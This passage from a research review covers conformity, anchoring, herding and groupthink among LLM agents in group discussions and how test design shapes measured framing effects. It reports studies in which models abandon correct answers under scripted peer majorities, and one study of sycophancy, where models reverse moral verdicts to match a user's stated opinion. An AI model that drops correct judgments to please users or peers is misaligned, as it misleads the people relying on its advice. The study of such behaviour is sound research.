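Here x_partner is the partner's current opinion, m is the position the model tends towards on the topic, and x_first is the first speaker's opening opinion. The third term represents a tendency to agree with any statement. To distinguish this tendency from a view on the topic, the researchers also asked about each statement in negated form. The anchoring term applies only to the second speaker.

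The model's own tendency on the topic explained the most movement in all six models. The anchoring term predicted very little by itself, and it was slightly negative in five of the models, meaning that the second speaker tended to move away from the opening position. However, this is a weak test of whether an opening position has a lasting influence. In the first exchange, the partner's current opinion is also its opening one, so the anchoring term can only reflect whether the second speaker yields more than the first. Most of the movement happened in the first one or two exchanges, leaving little later movement for estimating a lasting pull.

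An agent that never gives up its opening position can have far more influence. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun, 2026), 50 copies of Llama 3.2 discussed policy questions for ten rounds, with every agent reading all the others. Up to ten agents always answered 2 on the same scale. The rest started between −1 and 1 and could move one step per round. The table shows their average shift. For comparison, the last column gives the shift for imaginary agents that start at 0 on average and adopt the average of everyone else's opinion each round.

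| Fixed agents | AI safety rules | Vaccine mandates | Immigration limits | Climate action | Simple averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.01 | 1.15 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.88 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.49 | 1.89 | 1.91 | 1.92 | 1.80 |

Berjawi and colleagues conclude that discussion in language amplifies a minority's influence, because the shifts were much larger than in a standard mathematical model. But they assumed that agents in that model give half their weight to their own first opinion. Without this attachment, the agents would shift about as far as Llama did with six or ten fixed agents, so the results do not require language to have any special persuasive power.

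On three of the four topics, opinions drifted upwards even without the fixed agents, so these agents were also arguing for the side that Llama already favoured. On climate action, opinions shifted less with two fixed agents than with none. Repeating the experiment with agents fixed at −2 would show how much of the movement was due to Llama's own tendency.

If the ten fixed agents had averaged opinions like the others, the whole group would have settled at about 0.4. Their position spreads instead of being diluted because they do not move while all the others do.

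### Attachment to one's own first answer

Attachment can protect a group when all members have it. Suppose each agent gives a weight a to its own first estimate and the rest to the group's current average:

new estimate = a × own first estimate + (1 − a) × current group average

The table applies this rule to the five estimates of deaths used earlier, after enough rounds for them to settle.

| Attachment a | Final estimates | Median | Mean |
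|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8 for all five | 36.8 | 36.8 |
| 0.5 | 28.4, 29.4, 30.9, 31.9, 63.4 | 30.9 | 36.8 |
| 1 | 20, 22, 25, 27, 90 | 25 | 36.8 |

If one agent estimates 90 because it read a misleading number, attachment to opening positions keeps the error from spreading, which helps a group that decides by the median. If 90 is correct and a low anchor has misled the other four agents, the same attachment prevents them from learning from the fifth. Attachment makes no difference to a group that decides by the mean.

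Some experiments have found very strong attachment to opening positions. *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) recreated the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades eleven others to acquit a defendant. In each run, twelve copies of either GPT-4o or Llama 4 Scout received personas based on the film's jurors. Each model had three runs under each of three conditions, and 17 of the 18 runs ended without a unanimous verdict. The table gives the average number of changed votes per run.

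| Condition | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Opening votes assigned, 11 to 1 for guilty | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Same, with an instruction to keep an open mind | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| No assigned votes | 0.7 | 3.3 |

Ersoz attributes the deadlock to anchoring, but an agent that keeps voting guilty may only be following its instructions. In two of the conditions, the prompt assigned each juror's opening vote. Without assigned votes, GPT-4o's jurors still hardly moved, and one Llama jury acquitted. But these jurors kept the rest of their personas, including biases and a way of speaking. Ersoz also suggests that GPT-4o's heavier safety training made it more rigid, but the two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to identify the cause.

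The agents in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* also rarely changed their positions and often cited their personas when justifying them.

Agents without such roles seem much less attached to their first answers. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), five copies of a model that differed only in their opening stance talked for 20 rounds. The researchers fitted the same kind of equation as above and found that the agents gave more than 80% of the weight to the group and less than 20% to their own opening stance.

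Comparisons with people support the same conclusion. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) reports that agents' answers followed those of their peers more closely than people's did, although first answers kept some influence in both cases. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), each agent started from the answer a real participant had given before a discussion. The agents reached full agreement more often than the human groups did. Counting only members who took part in the discussion, 52 to 57% of the human groups reached full agreement.

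These experiments used different models and tasks, so they do not prove that personas cause attachment to opening answers. Researchers could test this by giving the same model the same opening answers with and without a persona. If personas do cause it, a panel of "economists" and "physicians" would be slower to adopt one member's misleading number than a panel of copies without personas, but also slower to accept a correction.

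## Conformity, herding and groupthink among agents

Conformity can make a group's decision more or less sensitive to wording. Suppose six agents discuss the "die" version of the epidemic problem. The wording has led the first two speakers to favour the gamble, while the other four would choose the sure programme if they answered alone. If the four go along with the first two, the wording's effect spreads to the whole group, but if the two go along with the four, the effect disappears.

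Hardly any conformity studies have given a group two equivalent descriptions of the same choice. Most measured how readily agents adopt wrong or arbitrary answers from others, so any conclusions about framing have to be inferred from their results. One study came closer by rewording a logic puzzle.

### Evidence and pressure

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) explains that psychologists distinguish two kinds of conformity. In informational conformity, people follow others because they think those others are more likely to be right. In normative conformity, people go along with the group to gain acceptance or avoid the social consequences of disagreeing. A language model has no social standing to protect, but it may reproduce either kind of conformity because it learned from text written by people who had such standing.

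Treating other agents' answers as evidence makes sense only if those answers are at least partly independent. Suppose an agent gives the gamble a 70% chance of being the better programme, which is odds of 2.3 to 1. Three peers choose the sure programme, and the agent believes that each picks the better programme 60% of the time. If the peers judged independently, each answer multiplies the odds for the sure programme by 1.5 (0.6/0.4). Together they multiply the odds by 3.4, which is more than 2.3, so the agent should switch. But if the peers are copies that all reacted to the same wording, their combined answers may justify a factor little higher than 1.5, and the agent should keep its choice. An agent that mistakes copies for independent judges could therefore spread a frame's influence even if it responds only to what it believes is evidence.

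Group labels can affect conformity even when they carry no information about accuracy. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) told models that they belonged to "Group Blue" and labelled seven other participants blue or green. Twelve open-weight models adopted a unanimous wrong answer in 16.4% of cases when it came from their own group and 4.2% when it came from the other group, compared with 13.3% when nobody had a label. When the models had to explain their reasoning before answering, the gap narrowed, with rates of 8.0% for their own group and 4.8% for the other.

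More realistic labels had similar effects. Models adopted the wrong answer in 17.4% of cases when it was attributed to "AI assistants" like themselves and in 11.8% when it was attributed to "human participants", though the second figure did not differ significantly from the unlabelled baseline. Members of a panel might therefore agree more readily if their prompt introduces the others as fellow AI models.

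A wrong answer can sway a model even when it isn't attributed to anyone. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) compared wrong answers from named speakers with wrong answers repeated in the prompt without a speaker. One repeated answer changed the model's answer 91.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for one named speaker. The rates were closer with six repetitions (74.7%) and six speakers (62.7%). Some apparent conformity may thus be a response to repeated text. If the same holds for descriptions, a phrase such as "400 people will die" could gain influence each time an agent quotes it, even to disagree with it.

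### Scripted majorities

Most conformity experiments test one model among scripted peers. They follow the psychologist Solomon Asch, who in the 1950s asked people which of three lines matched a fourth after several accomplices had all named the same wrong line. Soffer and colleagues say participants agreed with the accomplices about 32% of the time, while *More Isn't Always Better* gives 37%.

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, January 2025) introduced BenchForm, a set of 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions for testing conformity, and tested 11 models on it, including GPT-4o and several sizes of Llama and Qwen. Each model answered alone, then again after six scripted agents had all given the right answer or all given the same wrong one. The table shows how often a model corrected its wrong answer after the agents gave the right one, and how often it changed a right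 answer to a wrong one after the agents answered wrongly.

| Model | Corrected by right peers | Misled by wrong peers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 98.7% | 95.3% |
| Qwen2 72B | 56.1% | 28.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.9% | 61.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35.9% | 14.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 29.0% | 10.0% |

Qwen2 7B copied its peers' answers almost regardless of what they were. Llama 3.1 405B accepted corrections about three times as often as it accepted errors, as one would expect if it checked other answers against its own reasoning. Llama 3.1 70B resisted both corrections and errors.

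Two further protocols gave the agents a shared history. Under the Trust protocol, the scripted agents answered correctly in earlier rounds and then gave a wrong answer to the final question. Under the Doubt protocol, they answered incorrectly in earlier rounds and then gave the right answer to the final question. Across the largest models of five series, 23.5% of originally right answers became wrong without a shared history, compared with 31.3% under Trust and 47.2% under Doubt.

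Weng and colleagues call all three figures conformity rates, but the last one, from the Doubt protocol, measures movement away from the peers. The peers in that protocol answer the final question correctly, so a model that gets it wrong has departed from them. It may have learned to discount their answers, or the many wrong answers in the prompt may have made it less accurate.

The Trust result describes conformity, which grew with the length of the history. For Llama 3 70B, the conformity rate rose from 33.9% after one earlier round to 44.4% after five. An agent that has been reliable so far may therefore have more influence over the others when a frame misleads it.

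Soffer and colleagues used a stricter measure. They scored only questions that the model had answered correctly on its own, and counted a response as conformity only if the model gave the same wrong answer as all seven peers. The conformity rate averaged 13.3% across the twelve models, which had 3 to 72 billion parameters. Among the six models that solved at least 70% of the questions unaided, it averaged 10.4%, about a third of Asch's 32%.

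The comparison with people is loose because Asch's participants could see the right answer, whereas the models' questions ranged from a text version of the line task to difficult science problems. On the line task, five of the twelve models had conformity rates above 32%, and all five had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Each model conformed most on the tasks it found hardest. Guessing may explain some of this pattern. A model that guesses on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, and if it then abandons that answer, the measure counts the lucky guess as a sound judgment.

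### One dissenter and many

When one accomplice gave the right answer, conformity among Asch's participants fell from about 32% to 5.5%. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, one right answer among the seven made no difference on average (13.3% without it and 14.1% with it). The table shows the effect of adding more right answers, by model size. These averages cover the eight tasks on which the researchers varied the number of dissenters.

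| Right answers among seven peers | Up to 4 billion parameters | 7 to 14 billion | 27 billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

The largest models conformed less with each added dissenter, as if they treated each one as evidence. The smaller models hardly changed until the dissenters nearly outnumbered the majority. In a framing test, a single agent who noticed that 200 survivors out of 600 means 400 deaths might therefore fail to sway a panel of small models. But the dissenters in this experiment gave only the letter of their answer, whereas an agent in a discussion could show the arithmetic.

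Adding peers to a unanimous majority does not always increase its influence. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) found that conformity grew with the number of unanimous peers, while adding peers who disagreed with one another had little effect on Llama 3 8B. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found conformity in every frontier model tested, but ten peers were often no more persuasive than five. The similarity between the peers' answer and the model's own mattered more, as models readily adopted similar answers but almost never distant ones.

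### How sure the agent is beforehand

In *Herd Behavior* (May 2025), Cho, Guntuku and Ungar measured how an agent's confidence affects how likely it is to change its answer. They recorded the probability a model gave each option of a multiple-choice question, then showed the model one peer's answer. That answer was the model's top choice, its second choice, its last choice, or an option drawn at random according to those probabilities. Their flip rate is the share of cases in which the model's top choice changed after it saw the peer's answer.

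| Peer's answer | Average flip rate | Academic questions (MMLU-Pro) | Opinion questions (GlobalOpinionQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own favourite | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Second choice | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Random draw | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Last choice | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.56 |

Models flipped most often when they had little confidence in their own answer and much in the peer's. The peer never stated how sure it was, so "perceived confidence" is the probability the model had assigned to the peer's answer before seeing the peer's response. Models therefore switch most easily between answers they already consider almost equally good. This fits the frontier models' preference for answers close to their own and suggests that conformity could be strong in a problem like the epidemic, where the two programmes are evenly matched.

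It also suggests one way discussion could create a framing effect that no member shows alone. Suppose an agent always picks the more probable option, and seeing one opposing peer halves the odds it gives to its own choice. Under the "saved" wording, the agent starts with an 80% probability for the sure programme, so the peer lowers its odds from 4 to 2 and it keeps its answer. Under the "die" wording, it starts at 60%, so its odds fall from 1.5 to 0.75 and it switches. This example is hypothetical, since Cho and colleagues used one wording per question.

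With several peers, the best predictor of whether a model changed its answer was the number of peers who agreed with it minus the number who disagreed. Models changed their answers most when the peers gave reasons, although reasons made almost no difference on opinion questions. Models also followed dissenters more when the prompt listed dissenters before supporters. But in the logic-puzzle experiments on list order, models followed whichever answers came last, so a general rule about position seems unlikely.

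Combining the presentation choices that increased herding gave a flip rate of 0.63 and the highest group accuracy, 0.29. Conformity can therefore improve a group's answers, though the most persuasive single peer made the model less accurate on factual questions.

Conformity rates can be far higher where no answer is provably right. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) studies pluralistic ignorance, in which group members publicly go along with a view that few of them privately hold. Conformity ranged from 64% for GPT-4o-mini to 92% for Llama 3.3 70B, and from 49% to 99% across models in scenarios about education. The much stronger DeepSeek V4 Pro conformed 79% of the time overall, so a model's general ability is a poor guide to how it will behave in a panel. If agents keep their private views while conforming in public, a secret ballot after the discussion would give a different decision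 from an open vote.

### Changes of answer that peers did not cause

An agent that changes its answer after reading its peers' responses might have changed it anyway. Hao, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (June 2026), using five copies of GPT-4o at a temperature of zero. The copies answered 4,900 academic questions and disagreed on about a fifth of them. On 1,040 of those questions, each agent then answered again under three separate conditions, starting from the same first answer each time.

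| What the agent saw before answering again | Changed its answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing from its peers | 37.0% |
| The peers' answers | 46.9% |
| The peers' answers and reasoning | 50.6% |

More than a third of the answers changed without peer influence. BenchForm compares one answer given alone with one given after hearing the peers, so its conformity rates include changes of this kind.

To separate the two, Hao and colleagues looked only at cases where the agent kept its answer when asked again alone. In 29.3% of these, it adopted a peer's answer after seeing its peers' choices. They call this strict conformity.

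Even this figure probably includes some instability, because one repetition is a weak test of whether an answer is stable. If every agent had a 37% chance of changing its answer each time, whatever it saw, then 37% of the agents that kept their answer in the first condition would change it in the second by chance alone. Chance explains less than this because real agents differ, and those that keep their answer once are likely to be more stable than average. Asking these agents a second time without peers would measure how often they change by chance. The 10-point rise in the overall rate of change is a more cautious estimate of the peers' net effect.

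Instability also depends on the model and the instructions. Without peers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers on these questions and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. On another set of questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. The phrasing of a debate prompt can therefore produce changes that look like conformity, although this comparison varied the instruction and not the description of a choice.

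In the 960 cases of strict conformity, agents switched from a wrong answer to the right one 349 times, from the right answer to a wrong one 295 times, and from one wrong answer to another 316 times. The gains and losses largely cancelled out when the group voted. The majority was right on 77.35% of all questions both after the agents had reconsidered alone and after they had read one another's reasoning.

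An agent's final accuracy depended heavily on how many of its peers were correct. In an experiment with constructed peer answers, GPT-4o was correct 5.6% of the time when none of its four peers was correct, 14.0% with one correct peer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. A majority of correct peers can evidently correct a mistaken agent, but a single one seldom does.

Hao and colleagues also tested whether agents respond to the quality of an argument. They chose 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, gave each model the right answer as its own previous answer, and then showed it a wrong answer from a single peer. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

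| What the peer wrote | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Claim that the answer is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text that does not solve the problem | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Plausible but wrong reasoning | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Empty text made GPT-4o more likely to accept the wrong answer and DeepSeek less likely, so the content of the text seems to have had some effect on DeepSeek. Plausible reasoning misled all three models the most. A slanted argument for one programme might also mislead models in a framing test, especially if it is accurate but omits the other description.

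### Early choices in large populations

Scripted peers don't react to the model being tested. In a real discussion, one agent's choice influences the next, which may influence a third. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (October 2026), Hashemi, Ji and colleagues studied such chains in populations of 13 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 3. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs and could see how often earlier participants had downloaded each one.

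Each agent saw 48 song titles, picked four, read their lyrics and recommended as many of the four as it liked. For each model, 1,440 agents chose without any information about others. Another 16 populations of 720 agents, called worlds, started with no recommendations and developed separately, with agents seeing how many recommendations each song had received so far. Eight worlds listed the titles in random order, and the other eight listed the most recommended songs first.

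To measure how far a world departed from independent judgment, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(i) log[p(i) / q(i)]

Here p(i) is song i's share of the recommendations in that world, and q(i) is its share among the agents who chose independently. The result is zero if the shares are identical. If there were only two songs, equally popular among independent agents, a world where one received 90% of the recommendations would score 0.37.

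Average divergence was about nine times the human figure when titles were in random order and four times when they were ordered by popularity. GPT-5 came close to the human level in popularity-ordered worlds, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far. Models that scored higher on a general intelligence index tended to diverge less.

Parallel worlds of the same model often favoured different songs, and early choices had lasting effects. For all 13 models, the choices of the first 30 agents in the popularity-ordered worlds predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal to independent agents did. People also relied on early choices, but they tended to correct them. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, popularity matched independent appeal more closely in the second half of the experiment than in the first. Among the models, the average change in this match was close to zero in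 the popularity-ordered worlds.

The comparison with people is approximate, because the people listened to music and chose how many songs to try, while the agents read lyrics and had to pick four. The agents also exchanged no arguments, and no song was objectively the right choice. Members of a debating panel, by contrast, could give one another reasons to abandon a poor early choice.

If similar cascades occur in panels, a frame that sways the first few agents could determine the whole group's decision, but so could chance differences among those agents.

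### Agreement without examination

Groupthink is agreement reached by suppressing doubts and alternatives instead of examining them. High conformity in individual agents is not enough to show groupthink, because a group can conform to a position it has examined well. *GILCID* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats groupthink as a property of the group, and proposes a framework, based on groupthink theory and experiments with people, for testing whether it emerges when language models interact.

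Similarity between agents' statements is not enough to identify groupthink. In *The Social Laboratory*, Reza found that debating agents consistently reached high agreement in meaning, averaging above 0.88. Agents can reach such agreement by suppressing objections, but also by answering them or by sharing the same views from the start.

Transcripts provide more direct evidence. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) classified what went wrong in 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. The agents were open-weight models, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-OSS 120B, and the tasks ranged from medical questions to programming. A language model did most of the labelling, and its detailed labels agreed well with human annotators' labels on a sample of 200 debates.

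Premature consensus, meaning agreement without independent checking, occurred in 1,913 (60%) of the failed debates. In 1,053 debates, the agents treated agreement as a reason to agree, and in 571 the group settled on an early answer that later rounds failed to change. The most common label, "persistent wrong framing" (1,993 debates), refers to a misreading of the task that survives correction, not to gain or loss wording.

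Successful debates had the same problems less often. Premature consensus appeared in 20% of a sample of successful debates and in 71% of comparable failed ones. The real difference may be smaller, because labellers of the failed debates knew the outcome and were looking for its causes, whereas labellers of the successful debates were not told the outcome.

Comparing first and final answers avoids this problem. Pitre and colleagues report how often the first majority was right and whether the final answer was. From their figures, groups corrected about 34% of wrong first majorities and abandoned about 9% of right ones, so discussion helped overall. On a set of ethical judgments, however, they corrected only 11% of wrong majorities and abandoned 17% of right ones. Ethical judgments are hard to prove, as is the choice between the two epidemic programmes. Discussion might therefore be less likely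 to correct a frame's influence in that problem than the overall figures suggest.

Larger groups were no better at using a minority's knowledge. With three agents, a correct minority prevailed over an initial majority that was wrong in 7.9% of debates and was overruled in 11.4%. With seven agents, the figures were 2.5% and 17.7%.

### When agreement does not track accuracy

The replay of human discussions mentioned earlier compares consensus in models and people more directly. The participants had solved the Wason selection task, in which people decide which of four cards to turn over to test a rule, such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* recreated 100 of the human groups with copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash that started from the participants' answers.

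Human and model groups are difficult to compare fairly because the record keeps the original answers of people who never spoke, which can make a human group look divided. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone spoke, 51.1% reached full agreement. The model groups did so in 85.2% of cases in ordinary chat mode and in 95.6% with reasoning switched on.

Not all of this agreement came from discussion. Reasoning groups were unanimous in 100.0% of cases when agents could read one another's messages, and still in 91.0% when the software hid them. The reasoning agents mostly abandoned the human answers they had received and independently arrived at the model's own answer. In chat mode, visible messages raised agreement from 31.0% to 87.0%, so discussion accounted for most of it. A panel of reasoning models may therefore be nearly unanimous with very little conformity.

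To prevent the models from recalling the puzzle's well-known solution, the study also replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with the words "maple", "birch", "lantern" and "candle", while keeping the logical structure. The table shows how the groups' decisions changed.

| Mode and version | Agreed on the right cards | Agreed on wrong cards | No full agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, letters and numbers | 54.0% | 32.0% | 14.0% |
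| Chat, words | 36.7% | 43.3% | 20.0% |
| Reasoning, letters and numbers | 84.0% | 12.0% | 4.0% |
| Reasoning, words | 24.7% | 74.0% | 1.3% |

Reasoning groups agreed almost every time on both versions of the problem, but they were usually right on the first and usually wrong on the second. Their decisions depended heavily on how the problem was presented, and this was not apparent from their level of agreement.

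The two versions are not quite frames of the same choice. The rule sounds less natural with words, the words' everyday meanings may have influenced the answers, and the original puzzle was probably in the model's training data. The control with hidden messages used only the letters and numbers, so it cannot show whether discussion increased or reduced the difference between the versions compared with agents answering alone.

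## How the design of a framing test shapes its result

The choices experimenters make before running any models can determine whether discussion seems to amplify or dampen a framing effect. Simple calculations show how much these choices can change a result.

### Flips that the wording did not cause

Suppose a group picks the sure programme in half of its runs under both wordings of the epidemic problem. The framing effect is zero, yet one run under "saved" and one under "die" will give different decisions half the time. If p and q are the probabilities of the sure programme under the two wordings, and the runs are independent,

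flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

If a group chooses an option 30% of the time under one framing and 70% under the other, the flip rate is 58%. This framing effect of 40 percentage points raises the flip rate only 8 points above the 50% that chance alone produces in an evenly divided group.

Repeated runs under the same wording provide a baseline. At 30% or at 70%, two such runs differ 42% of the time. Subtracting the average same-wording flip rate from the flip rate between wordings gives a simple result:

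excess flip rate = (p − q)²

Here the excess is 16 points, because the excess is the square of the shift and 0.4 squared is 0.16. Zhang and colleagues' follow-up on practical advice found flip rates of 34.3% between frames and 7.1% within them, an excess of 27.2 points. If each shift was between two of the three permitted answers, that excess corresponds to a typical shift of about 52 points per question, so the raw flip rate understates the effect.

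The excess does not show the direction of the framing effect. If the "die" wording moves half of the items 40 points towards the gamble and the other half 40 points away from it, the excess is still 16 points, but the average framing effect is zero. A test therefore needs to report both the excess and the average effect.

Repeated runs are also a lenient baseline, because any rewording may change an answer. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared framing with plain paraphrase on dilemmas from ethics, medical triage, law and personal relationships. They rewrote each dilemma to emphasize particular values, stress short-term or long-term consequences, or make one option more vivid. The table shows the share of decisions that changed, with the share for plain paraphrase in brackets.

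| Change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 39.9% (18.0%) | 36.3% (21.4%) | 47.2% (21.5%) |
| Time horizon | 30.2% (23.3%) | 23.0% (15.9%) | 37.9% (19.8%) |
| Vividness | 17.4% (18.5%) | 8.6% (11.3%) | 14.0% (14.0%) |

Vivid wording changed no more decisions than a paraphrase. Rewriting for values had a clear effect, but it may have changed more than the presentation. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", which a reader could take as a different judgment of the post.

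### Discussions that start almost the same

Discussion can enlarge the effect of even trivial rewording. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had committees of five agents discuss 12 policy scenarios, each with three options, for 20 rounds. They ran Qwen2.5-7B on a single machine with all randomness removed, so that repeating a discussion reproduced it exactly. They used 20 versions of each scenario (the original, ten rephrasings and nine formatting changes) and checked by hand that the facts and options stayed the same.

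Discussions of different versions of the same scenario diverged over the rounds, and in several scenarios the committee's recommendation often changed with the version. When the agents judged once without discussion, the recommendation usually depended less on the version.

The researchers measured drift as the average distance between the committees' preferences in each round, and estimated how fast the logarithm of that distance grew from round 3 to round 20. They also ran committees of commercial models at a temperature of zero, where the same prompt led to different discussions. In one health scenario, the growth rate was 0.022 per round for five copies of GPT-4.1-mini, 0.054 when the copies had roles, and 0.095 for a mixture of models without roles. Over 17 rounds, these rates multiply the distance by about 1.5, 2.5 and 5. Giving agents access to 3 earlier arguments instead of 15 slowed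 the drift in all four scenarios tested.

Most debates last two to four rounds, which leaves less time for drift. But the deterministic committees show that a group with no variation between repeat runs can still change its decision for reasons unrelated to gains and losses. Suppose the probability that a group picks the sure programme has a standard deviation of 15 points across phrasings of the same frame. The difference between one "saved" phrasing and one "die" phrasing then has a standard deviation of 21 points even if there is no framing effect, and extra runs do not reduce it. Averaging over five phrasings per frame reduces it to 9.5 points.

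### Percentage points or odds

Suppose a change of wording raises the share choosing the sure programme from 50% to 70% in single models and from 90% to 97% in groups. The effect is smaller in groups when measured in percentage points (7 compared with 20), but larger when measured as an odds ratio (3.6 compared with 2.3). The odds rise from 9 to 32.3 in groups and from 1 to 2.3 in single models.

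Both scales are valid. As with Gemini 2.5 Flash and the information cards, percentage points measure how much the wording changes the advice, while odds account for the limited room for change near 100%. A claim of amplification is safest when the two scales agree. If the groups had moved from 45% to 75%, for example, the effect would be larger on both scales, at 30 percentage points and an odds ratio of 3.7.

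The choice of items raises the same issue. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) measured how often eleven recent models reversed a moral verdict after a user stated the opposite opinion, and compared this with identical conversations in which the user stated no opinion. Averaged over ten of the models, the opinion's effect was about 40 points larger on items where a model's own repeated answers were divided than on items where they all agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 92 points on the ten most divided items and 25.5 points over all 240. A study that tested groups on divided items and single models on unanimous ones could find amplification that discussion did not cause.

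Items can also leave room for choices to shift in only one direction. When Chandramouli and Gernand gave models no information cards, the models chose the safe option 83% to 100% of the time under gain wording. A group could hardly choose it more often, so any amplification would have to come from the loss wording. An experimenter can avoid this by adjusting the gamble's odds in a pilot until a single model chooses the safe option about 50% of the time, averaged over the two frames.

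### How many groups a test needs

Testing for amplification means comparing two framing effects, which takes four cells: single models and groups, each under two wordings. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between the two effects at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs in each cell is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + p₃(1 − p₃) + p₄(1 − p₄)] / d²

Here p₁ to p₄ are the shares choosing the sure programme in the four cells. When all are near 50%, the square bracket is about 1. Detecting a difference of 10 points then takes about 7.84 / 0.01, or 784, runs in each cell. The total is 3,136 runs, half of them full discussions. Detecting a 10-point framing effect in groups alone would take only 784 runs in total.

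The difference between the two effects may also be smaller than the effects themselves. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) shows that estimating such a difference gives twice the standard error of estimating an average effect. If the difference is also half as large as the average effect, the test needs 16 (4²) times as many runs.

These figures treat every run as an independent draw, but 784 runs of the epidemic problem would reveal little about other problems. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula for evaluations that ask the same questions of two models and repeat the answers. Adapted to four cells with choices near 50%, the number of items is

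I = 7.84 × (ω² + 1/K) / d²

K is the number of runs per item in each cell, and ω is the standard deviation across items of how much discussion changes the framing effect. The table uses ω = 20 points and d = 10.

| Runs per item in each cell | Items needed | Runs in each cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 815 | 815 |
| 10 | 110 | 1,100 |
| 30 | 58 | 1,740 |
| Unlimited | 32 | Unlimited |

No number of runs is enough if a test has fewer than 32 items. Chandramouli and Gernand used four topics, and they note that their intervals mainly reflect variation between repeated runs, not uncertainty about new scenarios. However, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that when researchers compare two models on the same questions, random variation in the answers typically adds more noise than the choice of questions. A pilot can show which source of noise is larger in a given test.

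Treating related answers as independent makes a test look more precise than it is. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. It recommends resampling whole questions, not individual paraphrases, when estimating uncertainty. In a group experiment, the six members' answers are also related because the members have read one another's messages.

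Showing that discussion makes no important difference takes even more runs. Suppose the experimenter counts changes of less than 10 points in either direction as unimportant and requires the whole 95% interval to lie within that range. If the true change is zero, 784 runs per cell give only a 60% chance of meeting this standard, and about 1,050 give an 80% chance.

### Choosing the baseline

A debating group uses many model calls, so comparing it with a single answer mixes the effect of discussion with that of extra computation. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies of multi-agent systems. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a group beat a single answer, its advantage disappeared against a baseline that sampled several answers. In Choi and colleagues' data, accuracy across 14 pairings of model and benchmark averaged 67.0% for one answer, 71.5% for a debate of five agents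 and 74.7% for a vote of five. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) found that debate between small models beat a single agent by 3 to 7 points on three tasks but lost this advantage against a vote of nine independent answers.

For accuracy, researchers often recommend a vote that costs as much as the debate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates its size. If K agents debate for T rounds, and each reads the other agents' latest answers before revising its own, the debate uses as many tokens as

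k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent answers. Here r is the length of an answer divided by the combined length of the prompt and the answer. For six agents and four rounds, with prompts and answers of equal length, k is 24 + 45, or 69.

An equal-cost vote is a more doubtful baseline for framing, because the number of votes changes the effect. Suppose a single model chooses the sure programme 55% of the time under one wording and 45% under the other, a framing effect of 10 points. The effect grows to 19 points in a vote of six and to about 60 in a vote of 69. A discussing group of six with an effect of 30 points would amplify the effect compared with six votes and dampen it compared with 69. Only the comparison with six votes isolates the effect of discussion. The comparison with 69 may interest someone deciding how to spend a fixed budget, but if the aim is to reduce framing effects, a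 single answer would be better than either panel.

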